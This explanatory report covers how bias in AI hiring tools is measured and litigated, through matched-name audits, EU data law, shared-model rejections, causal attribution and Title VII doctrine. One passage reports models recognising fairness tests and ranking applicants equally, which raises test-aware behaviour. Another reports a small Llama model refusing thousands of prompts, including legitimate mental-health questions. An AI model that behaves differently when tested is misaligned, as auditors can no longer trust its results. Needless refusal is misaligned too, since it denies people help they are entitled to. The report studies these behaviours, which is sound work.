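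Analysts who lack demographic data often infer it. A common method for race combines an applicant's surname with the racial make-up of her neighbourhood to estimate the probability that she belongs to each group. Errors in these estimates usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose an employer selects 20% of group A and 15% of group B, the groups are the same size, and the method mislabels a random 20% of each. The people labelled A are then 80% A and 20% B, so their selection rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 15% = 19%. The rate for those labelled B is 16%. The measured gap is three points instead of five, and the ratio of the selection rates is 0.84 instead of 0.75, so an employer that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. A single employer would need about 2,500 applicants per group, not 900, to detect the smaller gap.

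But the errors may not be random, since the model receives the same names the analyst uses. Suppose it marks down only people in group B with distinctive names, who make up half the group. It selects 10% of them and 20% of everyone else, giving group B an overall rate of 15%. If the analyst's method recognises only the distinctive names, the estimated gap is 10 percentage points, when the real gap is 5. A defendant could reasonably challenge that estimate. Matched-input tests avoid the problem because the researcher chooses the name.

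European data-protection law adds a legal barrier. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the use of data on ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The prohibition does not cover data on sex or age. Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act created an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment and credit-scoring tools. They may use the prohibited data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

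That permission did not cover employers that only use a system, even though they are the ones with the applicants. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would extend the permission to deployers and to AI systems and models generally. The EU's legislators changed parts of the package before it took effect in July 2026, so a deployer should check the adopted article before relying on the wider permission, especially how strictly it requires the data to be necessary. Even if employers are allowed to use the data, they do not have to, and applicants do not have to supply it. A ban on passing on personal data would also make it hard to link one person's applications across employers, though it should not stop employers from sharing totals that identify nobody.

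### Applicants whom every employer rejects

A shared model can also cause harm that selection rates do not show. Suppose every applicant applies to ten of the 200 employers. If the ten decisions are independent, 0.80¹⁰ = 11% of group A and 0.85¹⁰ = 20% of group B get no interviews. If the model instead gives each person the same result every time, 80% of group A and 85% of group B get no interviews, and the rest get ten each. Each employer still interviews 20% of group A and 15% of group B. Its ratio is 0.75 and its z is 0.93 in both cases, so testing each employer separately could not distinguish them.

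*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that an arbitrary decision by one employer is not necessarily a serious wrong, since the applicant can try elsewhere, but an arbitrary rule that many employers share can be, because it can shut the same person out of a large part of the job market. The rule need not involve a protected characteristic. For example, a model might score résumés with an unusual format lower, and a person rejected everywhere for that reason has no discrimination claim unless the format is more common in a protected group.

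*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure the effect. It divides the share of people who fail with every decision-maker by the share expected if the decisions were independent. For group B in the example, with identical results from every decision-maker, the ratio is 0.85 / 0.197, or about 4.3. In the paper's experiments, models trained on the same data reliably failed the same individuals more often than independence would predict. Sharing a foundation model (another name for a general-purpose model) had mixed effects that depended on how the developers adapted it. This suggests that differences between employers' prompts might reduce these repeated failures somewhat, but the models tested predate today's chatbots, so the idea would need testing on current ones.

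A later study, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), examined commercial systems across 11 datasets of text, images and speech and found that some people got wrong results from every available model. Improvements to individual models mostly helped people whom another model already classified correctly.

Switching to another provider may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. The study included a résumé-screening task but did not follow real applicants from one employer to the next.

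Using independent decisions as the baseline favours the claimant, because careful human recruiters would also agree about many candidates. For example, every hospital should reject an applicant for a nursing job who has no nursing licence. A fairer test is whether employers that share a model all reject the same qualified person more often than employers that use different models or their own recruiters. This requires records that follow individuals across employers and an independent judgment of who was qualified. A recruitment-software company whose applicants use one account for many employers might have such records, but it would be reporting on its own product.

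## Testing models with matched inputs

A researcher who cannot get an employer's selection rates can still run a matched-input test on the underlying model, usually by changing the name on an application. Social scientists have tested human employers this way for decades by sending them fictitious applications. In one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

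### How a test works

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested whether an applicant's name affects a language model's decision to offer a phone interview. They started with 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers showed the model one applicant at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no".

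If both applicants in a pair get the same answer, the pair reveals no difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. Only the applicant with the White name got a yes in 953 of them, and only the one with the Black name in 443, so the gap in interview rates was

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points.

If the names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs would split roughly in half. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

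χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so luck is not a plausible explanation here.

Matching also makes the test more sensitive. Real applicants differ in many ways besides their group, and those differences can hide a small gap. To detect a gap of two percentage points between real applicants, such as 20% versus 18%, an analyst would need about 6,000 people from each group. About 1,000 matched pairs would have been enough to detect the gap in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

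A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can accept an application on one run and reject the same application on the next. Researchers can repeat each request many times or lower the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness. They also have to allow for the number of comparisons they make. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models. If none were biased and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one model would fail at the 5% level would still be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. A common remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 14 = 0.0036. At this stricter threshold, the results for two models that had appeared to favour Black names were no longer statistically significant.

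Matched-input tests are probably the strongest evidence an outsider can get without the company's help. A complaint shows that someone had a bad outcome but not why, and a difference in selection rates may reflect qualifications. In a matched-input test, the researcher changes one signal and keeps the rest of the input the same, so if the answers differ by more than chance would explain, that signal must be the cause. However, providers' terms of use may restrict such testing.

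### Which applicants the models favour

Early studies found opposite results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. They added names to more than 500 publicly available résumés and examined the 10% that matched each job best. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. White men's names did better than Black men's names every time.

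In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested eight chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, changing the name, pronouns and other signs of race and gender, and asked the models to score them from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher scores to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones.

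The 85.1% figure measures how often a gap was statistically significant, not how large it was. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, used the same data to calculate selection-rate ratios for White and Black men with one of the three models. The ratio averaged 0.76. It fell below four-fifths in 55% of the simulated screenings, but below 0.67, a threshold they derived from statistical significance, in only 21%. They also reviewed 28 sets of published results on the fairness of hiring tools, of which 21 gave a single number with no indication of how much it might vary.

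A model can also pass a simple test and fail a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models a résumé and an instruction not to discriminate, and found little bias. They then added a real company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and White applicants grew from 2 points to 11. They suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was responsible, but deleting it left the gaps about the same in the three commercial models they checked.

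Gao and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison, which covered 14 models. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo significantly favoured White applicants. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black applicants, at least before correction for multiple comparisons, and the other four showed no significant difference.

Newer models may show even smaller disparities. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, the shortlisting rate for Black applicants was 0.2 percentage points lower than for White applicants, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −0.5 to +0.2. To check the test's power, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. The test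 reliably found the large ones but not the smallest. In the lending and triage rankings, it could have missed a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study.

In November 2026, however, Keita and colleagues found a consistent advantage for men. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary, acting as either a regular recruiter or a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role.

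| Study | Models | Task | Whom the models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Match résumés to jobs | White applicants in 85% of tests; men in 52%, women in 11% |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8 chat models, up to early 2024 | Score real applications | Women and, in general, minority applicants, moderately |
| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models, up to 2025 | Decide on interviews, with realistic details | Black applicants and women, by up to 12 points |
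| Gao and colleagues | 14 models, 2023–2026 | Decide on phone interviews | 2023 model: White applicants and men, by about 2 points. Later models: Black applicants (up to 3 points) and women (up to 5.8), or nobody |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 models current in 2026 | Rate, shortlist and rank | Nobody, significantly |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 mostly older models | Estimate salaries | Men, by 1.0% to 2.8%; race differences less consistent |

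### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that the models changed. OpenAI's models went from a 2.1-point advantage for White names in GPT-3.5 Turbo to a 0.6-point advantage for Black names in GPT-4o mini (2024) and no significant difference in GPT-5.4 mini (2026). Gao and colleagues think that developers' later rounds of behavioural training first overcorrected and then came closer to neutral. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their evidence for the older pattern comes from a single model. Gaebler and colleagues tested a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on applications for teaching jobs and found that it favoured women and minorities. Either the update or the type of application reversed the bias, and the two studies can't show which.

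Results also depend on the task. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women for interviews by 2.1 points, while Keita and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model estimated higher salaries for men. A model that estimates salaries might be predicting what employers pay, and so reproduce an existing pay gap, even if it would not prefer a man for the job. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises an earlier study of advice from language models that also found worse outcomes for women and minorities, and the worst for Black women.

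Some studies change more than the name. In an example from Keita and colleagues, "Mrs. Emily Walker" is an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while "Mr. Ryan Allen" has the same work history but is a "technical" professional and "technical lead". To separate the effect of the gender markers from that of the descriptions, they gave both versions of 300 résumés the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns then raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where the effect was detectable, it accounted for a third to three-fifths of the original gap. The rest came from the descriptions, which a woman writing her own résumé could partly avoid.

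A test can also introduce bias. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the applicant listed first in a group of four gained 0.11 places in the ranking, at least as large an effect as any they measured for race or gender. A tester who always listed the White applicant first could mistake this for racial bias. They nearly made a similar mistake. When they reworded their instructions, applications with Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points on the five-point scale, but in that part of the experiment the Black names were on weaker applications. When they compared comparable applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

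Rewording the instructions had little effect in either study that tried it. Gaebler and colleagues had a model translate their prompt into another language and back, and got similar results. The company descriptions and selectivity rules that Karvonen and Marks added made a much bigger difference. Testers probably need to match the employer's situation more than the exact wording of its instructions.

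### What changing a name measures

Keita and colleagues note that a name suggests a person's education, income and citizenship as well as their race. Names also differ in how common they are, which affects how often they appear in a model's training data. Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the US population. When they used equally common names instead, the result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

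The better version depends on the legal claim. Equally common names come closer to isolating race, which is the issue in a disparate-treatment claim. But Black applicants tend to have names that appear less often in text, and they lose interviews if a model penalises rare names. A disparate-impact claim concerns that loss, so a test with names that reflect the population is more informative for that claim.

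Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor at Yale, made a more fundamental objection in a 2019 article, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*. A matched test treats race as something a researcher can change while everything else stays the same, like the dose of a drug. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race can't be isolated like this because it is a social category made up of the meanings, history and treatment attached to a group of people. A name signals race only through those associations, so the test changes many things at once, and removing the associations would leave no race to vary. The researcher also has to decide which differences between applicants to hold fixed, which depends on a view of what race is and which treatment is unfair. On this argument, no experiment can establish discrimination without such a view.

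One reply is to claim only that the test measures how a model responds to a name. If the model marks down names that belong mostly to Black applicants, it disadvantages Black applicants whatever the reason. In a disparate-impact case, the claimant has to show that the employer's practice caused the disparity, but does not have to show that race did. This reply seems largely compatible with Kohler-Hausmann's argument, which is mainly about how to interpret such experiments. It helps less in a disparate-treatment case, because an employer could say that the model reacted to social class rather than race.

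Another reply is to use several signals and check whether they agree, but so far they do not agree very well. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement, and measured how each signal changed the answers. With the same kind of signal, the changes for Black and White users were almost perfectly correlated (about 0.98). With different kinds of signal for the same group, the correlation was only about 0.66. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers with some signals and less favourable answers with others. This supports Kohler-Hausmann's view that there is no single effect of race to find.

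Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, which they cannot do with a human recruiter. Karvonen and Marks calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on texts about Black people and on texts about White people, then neutralised that difference while the model screened résumés. They did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points, even when the only sign of race was a college such as Howard or Morehouse, which have mostly Black students. This suggests that names and colleges affect the model through a shared internal representation connected with race. That representation may well include class and everything else the model associates with Black Americans, but on Kohler-Hausmann's account those associations are part of what race is.

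### What providers report

Some effects are too rare to appear in a few thousand pairs. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) tested whether ChatGPT answered users differently depending on their names. The company replayed the opening messages of real chats with different names stored in ChatGPT's memory, and used another of its models to judge whether differences between the answers reflected a harmful stereotype. The quality of the answers did not depend on the name. The judging model flagged harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases, and in up to about 1% of cases in some areas with older models.

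The full paper, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), explains how the researchers allowed for chance. One user had asked for simple projects "for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time for everyone. In a quarter of random pairs, the man gets engineering and the woman gets education, which looks like a stereotype even though the name had no effect. In another quarter it is the other way round. The researchers therefore subtracted the reverse cases:

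net rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reversed pairs

Here the net rate is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. But ChatGPT chose engineering about 95% of the time with the name Anthony and about half the time with Ashley, so the net rate for that question is roughly 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45.

If 0.3% of pairs are stereotyped and 0.2% reversed, a test needs about 39,000 pairs to detect the net rate of 0.1% with 80% power. The study covered 66 tasks, so measuring each separately would take about 2.6 million pairs. Outsiders can buy answers on that scale, as Tonneau and colleagues did, but they do not know what users ask. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody else can directly reproduce their results, because the chats are private. OpenAI also used its own model as the judge. It agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race, so the racial results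 are less reliable.

The study provides little evidence about hiring decisions. Eloundou and colleagues point out that people use ChatGPT more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. Story writing produced the most stereotypes of any task. OpenAI said the method had become part of its standard evaluations.

Providers also publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, when they release a major model. In its *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic states that the two models perform similarly to earlier ones on prompts about bias and integrity. An employer cannot learn from this how the models rank applicants. Another Anthropic card's section on bias and integrity covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering.

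That benchmark asks questions about short stories. In one, an Asian man has been caught with heroin and a Black man is his drug counsellor, and the model has to say which of them uses drugs. A model that always answers correctly has avoided a crude stereotype, but it could still score one group's résumés slightly lower. Political even-handedness is less relevant still to employment law, since Title VII does not cover political opinions. Yet Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls it "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias". A lawyer who looks up "bias" in a system card may therefore find results that are not about employment discrimination.

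### From a test result to a rejected applicant

Suppose a published test finds that a model favours men, and a woman learns that an employer used the same model when it rejected her. The employer can point out that the test used invented applications. Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision, and Keita and colleagues took their résumés from a dataset whose uploader says they came from a résumé-building website. The employer's applicants may be different, and so may its cut-off. Gaebler and colleagues found that if an employer interviewed only teachers with the top score from GPT-3.5, Black and Hispanic applicants would do better than White ones. If it also accepted the second-highest score, White applicants would do better. (These were the original applications, and the estimates were imprecise.)

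The woman would also have to show that the bias affected her in particular. In the test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, changing the name changed the decision in only 5.8% of pairs.

A woman rejected by an employer's AI model might test for discrimination by submitting her résumé to the model under her own name and then under a man's. If the model rejects the first version and accepts the second, random variation could be the reason. For a borderline applicant with a 50% chance of acceptance on each run, this happens in a quarter of such tests even if the name has no effect. She would need about 380 runs of each version to distinguish a 50% chance from a 60% chance. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this randomness. Gao and colleagues treat the answers as fixed at that setting, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that some can remain random. The employer probably ran her application only once. Even if she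 proved that her chances were 50% as a woman and 60% as a man, the name may have decided as few as a fifth of the rejections of women like her.

The employer will also say that its prompt was different. Karvonen and Marks's results make this a serious argument, since adding a company description or setting a stricter cut-off can create a gap or remove one. But for the same reason, a provider's finding of no gap on a simple prompt is weak evidence that the employer's more detailed prompt produces none.

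The provider's current model may also behave differently from the one that made the decision. A woman rejected by GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 who tested GPT-5.4 mini in 2026 would find no significant gap between men and women, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured men by 1.9 points. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording the exact version they test, as Gaebler and colleagues did. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone who kept a copy can run it again later. For other models, testers depend on the provider to keep old versions available.

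A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for the names. When asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They ranked the applicants equally in every case. They also gave equal ranks when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the equal ranks are not clear evidence that the models were hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on a disguised version, in which the applicants also differed in quality. In that version, the models said without being asked that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

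A name test that finds no difference does not clear the employer either, because names are only one possible source of disparity. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the applications, and the selection-rate ratios barely changed. Software could still predict the applicants' race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text. A model that ignores names would pass a name test but could still mark down jobs or phrases that are more common in one group's résumés.

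A published test could still help the woman make her complaint plausible enough to survive dismissal. Repeating the test with the employer's own applications, prompt and model version, changing only the names, would produce much stronger evidence. Gaebler and colleagues came close to this for the applications, which they could obtain through a public records request because the employer was a public school district. Public records laws don't require a private company to hand over its applicants' files.

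## Tracing a disparity to the model, the deployer or a human

Suppose the employer that interviewed 20 of 100 applicants from group A and 15 of 100 from group B hands over its applications, prompt and model version, and tests confirm that group B fares worse. A rejected applicant from group B still has to say what caused the gap. Grozdanovski (2025), writing about evidence in AI-assisted recruitment, explains that claimants usually argue that one event led to the actual outcome rather than another. The applicant would have to show that group B would have done better if one thing had been different, but there are at least six things to vary in her case.

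### One application, six links

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) places two more roles between the provider and the deployer: a fine-tuner, which trains the model further on specialised data, and an integrator, which builds it into a product such as recruitment software. One company can fill several of these roles. Choices made in all of them affect how the software processes an applicant's résumé before a recruiter sees it.

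| Link | Who controls it | How it could create, enlarge or cancel a gap | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Provider | It absorbs associations between groups and jobs from its training text | The same later tuning on a different base model |
| Later tuning | Provider or fine-tuner | It weakens those associations, overcorrects them or adds the bias of past hiring decisions | The same applications before and after tuning |
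| Product settings | Software company | They hide names, shorten résumés or ask for a bare yes or no | One setting changed at a time |
| Prompt | Employer or software company | It rewards a trait that is more common in one group | The employer's prompt and a plain list of job requirements |
| Ranking and cut-off | Employer or software company | A small gap in scores becomes a large gap in interviews if many applicants are near the cut-off | The same scores with different cut-offs |
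| Recruiter | Employer | The recruiter follows the ranking, corrects it or adds a bias | Recruiters' choices with and without the ranking |

Only the provider could make the first comparison, but anyone with the employer's files and access to the model could make the prompt and cut-off comparisons.

Settings that seem unrelated to race can affect racial disparities. In three commercial models, the company description that Karvonen and Marks added produced a racial gap of 6 to 9 percentage points when the models answered only yes or no. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it returned with the top-10% rule.

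Safety training can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. *HALF* (2025), a study of fairness in several fields, describes a small Llama model that refused more than 6,200 prompts in one test. It refused legitimate mental-health questions when they contained words such as "teenager". If recruitment software recorded a refusal as a score of zero, an applicant would lose an interview because of the model's safety training.

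The links also interact, so the gap may not divide neatly between them. Suppose an analyst reruns the employer's applications with a neutral prompt, with a different model and with both:

| | Employer's prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer's model** | 5-point gap | 2-point gap |
| **Different model** | 1-point gap | No gap |

Changing the prompt alone removes three points of the five-point gap, and changing the model alone removes four, so the two reductions add up to more than the gap itself. The provider can truthfully say that a better prompt would remove most of the gap, and the employer can truthfully say the same of a better model. Raman and colleagues warn that providers and deployers may blame each other in this way, and that it is often unclear whether the cause is the model, a later modification or misuse.

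An outsider who cannot vary the parts of a hiring system can compare employers instead. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes a study of real recommendations from one vendor whose tool many employers used. The study found significant adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants. People who applied for several jobs were also more likely to be rejected for all of them than if the companies had decided independently. This pattern is consistent with a cause in the shared tool, although employers with different tools might also reject the same weak applicants. At best, such a comparison can trace the disparity to the vendor's product, but not to a particular part of it.

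### Whether bias carries over from the base model

If the gap comes from the base model, all 200 employers may have it, and rewriting one prompt may not be enough. The bias transfer hypothesis is that biases from a model's initial training reappear in systems built on it. Ferrara concludes from earlier research that biases tend to survive fine-tuning and that reducing them in the base model reduces what carries over.

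Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested whether prompting has the same result. They used 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much more often a model linked an occupation to "he" than to "she", both when it continued a text and when it answered a question. Across 40 occupations, the biases in the two settings had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

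A high correlation means the pattern of bias persists, but the size of the bias can still change. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, for example, the correlation would be 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers asked a direct question, while the correlation remained high. Sivakumar and colleagues also compared base models with versions that the models' developers had trained to follow instructions. This training reduced the bias somewhat but left its pattern largely intact. The researchers do not claim to have shown causation.

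*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) similarly found that instruction training generally raised the models' expertise scores but did not substantially change the order of the demographic groups. After this training, the reading level of the models' answers differed more by age and education.

Other studies suggest that the fine-tuning data matter more than the original model. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) tested models that classify people's occupations from online biographies. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation in the final bias, and correcting the original model had little effect. However, changing the associations in the fine-tuning data only occasionally altered the results, and only in models without pre-training, so the findings do not fully support the paper's title. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), the gap between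 groups' rates of favourable outcomes was about 40% smaller after fine-tuning on data corrected for bias than after ordinary fine-tuning, both for GPT-4o mini and for a smaller open model.

Some of this disagreement arises because the studies examined different things. Many of the studies that found little transfer examined an older type of language model and used one measure of bias before fine-tuning and another afterwards, so a low correlation might only mean that the measures did not match. Prompting also leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike fine-tuning, so it is unlikely to erase what the model learned. If an employer only writes prompts, the model's associations will probably persist in some form. A software company that trains a model on its customers' past hiring decisions has more reason to worry about bias in those decisions.

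Neither group of studies lets anyone predict a hiring gap from the base model. *HALF* found that the same model showed different patterns of bias in different fields, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the research, describes the source and impact of these biases as poorly understood. Raman and colleagues agree that current knowledge gives limited insight into how a provider's choices affect fairness later on. They do not yet ask providers to disclose their training data, partly because there is no clear method for interpreting it. A claimant who obtained the data would be unlikely to find the five-point gap in it.

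### The specific practice and "robust causality"

Title VII may spare the applicant some of this work. She has to identify a particular employment practice that caused the disparity, but she could define that practice as using a specific model and prompt to rank applicants, then interviewing those above a specific cut-off. The employer adopted the model, the prompt and the cut-off, so she would not necessarily have to show which of them caused the disparity. Pointing only to the employer's use of AI would be too vague, much as the overall workforce figures were in *Wards Cove*.

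The employer may answer that the model, the prompt and the cut-off are separate practices and that she must choose one. She could then invoke the exception for elements that "are not capable of separation for analysis". A memorandum accompanying the 1991 amendment gives the example of height and weight requirements meant to measure strength, which a court may treat as one practice because they work together. The comparison is a good one because a prompt does nothing without a model. The two-by-two table above would also help her, since it shows that an analyst can swap the parts but has no correct way to divide the five points between them. It is uncertain whether a court would consider the parts inseparable for that reason.

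The recruiter's effect is easier to separate from the software's if the employer kept both the ranking and the final decisions. Suppose equal numbers of people applied from groups A and B. The software shortlisted 30 from group A and 20 from group B, and the recruiter interviewed 20 and 15 of them. The selection-rate ratio was 0.67 after the ranking and 0.75 after the recruiter's decisions, so the recruiter partly corrected the gap. This correction would not necessarily protect the employer. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a fair overall result does not excuse a test that disproportionately excluded Black candidates at an earlier stage.

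Defendants can also cite *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a case about where a state agency supported low-income housing. The Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but it called for "robust causality" to protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. A claim based on a statistical disparity fails unless the claimant can identify a policy of the defendant that caused the disparity.

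This is a strong defence if the gap comes from who applied. If the employer's own figures show equal rates within each job, it has no disparity to answer for, even if the pooled figures show one. The defence is weaker if the employer argues that the provider created the bias. In *Griggs*, Duke Power chose to require a diploma and a test, which put Black applicants at a disadvantage because of unequal schooling that the company had not created. The employer here likewise chose to rank people with this model. Its best argument is probably that the data on its own 200 applicants do not show a reliable gap. A matched-input test using the employer's real prompt and applications would then be the claimant's most direct evidence that the procedure, rather than chance, puts group B at a disadvantage.

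How much each party contributed to the disparity matters much more in a claim against the software company or the provider, because each could argue that its component was harmless until someone else used it badly.

### When a human made the decision

Employers will often say that a recruiter made the decision and the software only advised. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

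In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how much such a review changes. They recruited 575 people online, 528 of whom provided usable data, to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each person completed four tasks, with four minutes in each to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check attention and hide the study's purpose.

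In the first task, participants had no AI advice. In the others, they saw recommendations that the researchers wrote to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched the average of three real models. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| Simulated AI advice | How often the advice favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
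| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favours the others | 26% | 25% |
| Severely favours White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely favours the others | 0% | 9% |

When the advice was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from it. Even people who rated the advice as poor changed their choices. When severely biased advice favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants were 45% less likely to prefer White candidates than they were without advice.

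Because the researchers controlled the advice, the experiment is good evidence that biased advice can cause biased human choices, but it is weaker evidence about how often professional recruiters would follow it. The candidates being compared were equally qualified, so participants could accept the advice without choosing a weaker candidate. A recruiter might overrule a ranking that put a clearly worse candidate first. Participants also chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 tasks, which suggests that some were not reading closely. The researchers excluded those tasks, and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations.

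Some participants also took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, before they chose. The university reported that this reduced bias by 13%. The paper found an overall interaction between the order of the tasks and the status of the job, but none of the follow-up comparisons was significant, so employers can't rely on the test to reduce bias.

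In a real case, a high rate of agreement between recruiters and the software would not show whether the ranking influences the recruiters. They may be following it, or the software may rank good nurses highly and the recruiters would have chosen them anyway. An employer could find out by hiding the ranking from recruiters for a random sample of vacancies and comparing the results with those for the other vacancies. If group B does as well as other applicants when the ranking is hidden but worse when it is visible, the ranking is a cause of the disparity, even though a human made every decision.

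A Canadian case shows what happens without such a comparison. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian who had run a production workshop, applied for a permit to study management in Canada. A visa officer refused her application using Chinook, an Excel-based tool that arranges applicants' details in columns and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. Mehrara and her son argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. They also asked that, in cases involving Chinook, the court drop its usual presumption that officers have considered all the evidence.

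The Federal Court of Canada (2024) called the first argument speculative and rejected the second request. The applicants had pointed to missing user manuals, the similarity between the officer's affidavit and another officer's, and their own estimate of how long the officer had spent on the file. None of this showed what the officer would have decided without Chinook. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the ruling, says applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about such tools, though it doubts that Chinook should be called AI.

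Mehrara won anyway, because the officer's reasons did not fit her evidence. The officer saw no logical progression in her plans, but Mehrara had explained in detail how the course would help her run a workshop again. The court decided it could review the refusal using only her evidence and the officer's reasons. This was not a discrimination case, and a rejected job applicant could rarely win in the same way, since a private employer's rejection email seldom contains reasons a court could test.

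*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes the same defence in US insurance cases. Two Black homeowners accused State Farm of examining Black customers' claims more closely. State Farm said that its employees handled claims individually and at their own discretion, an argument that matters most when claimants want to sue as a group. UnitedHealth said that its algorithm for predicting patients' care needs only guided physicians. This defence partly worked against the company because its policies promised that physicians would make the decisions, so patients could argue that it had broken its contract if the physicians' authority was only nominal. Job applicants usually can't make this argument because they have no such contract.

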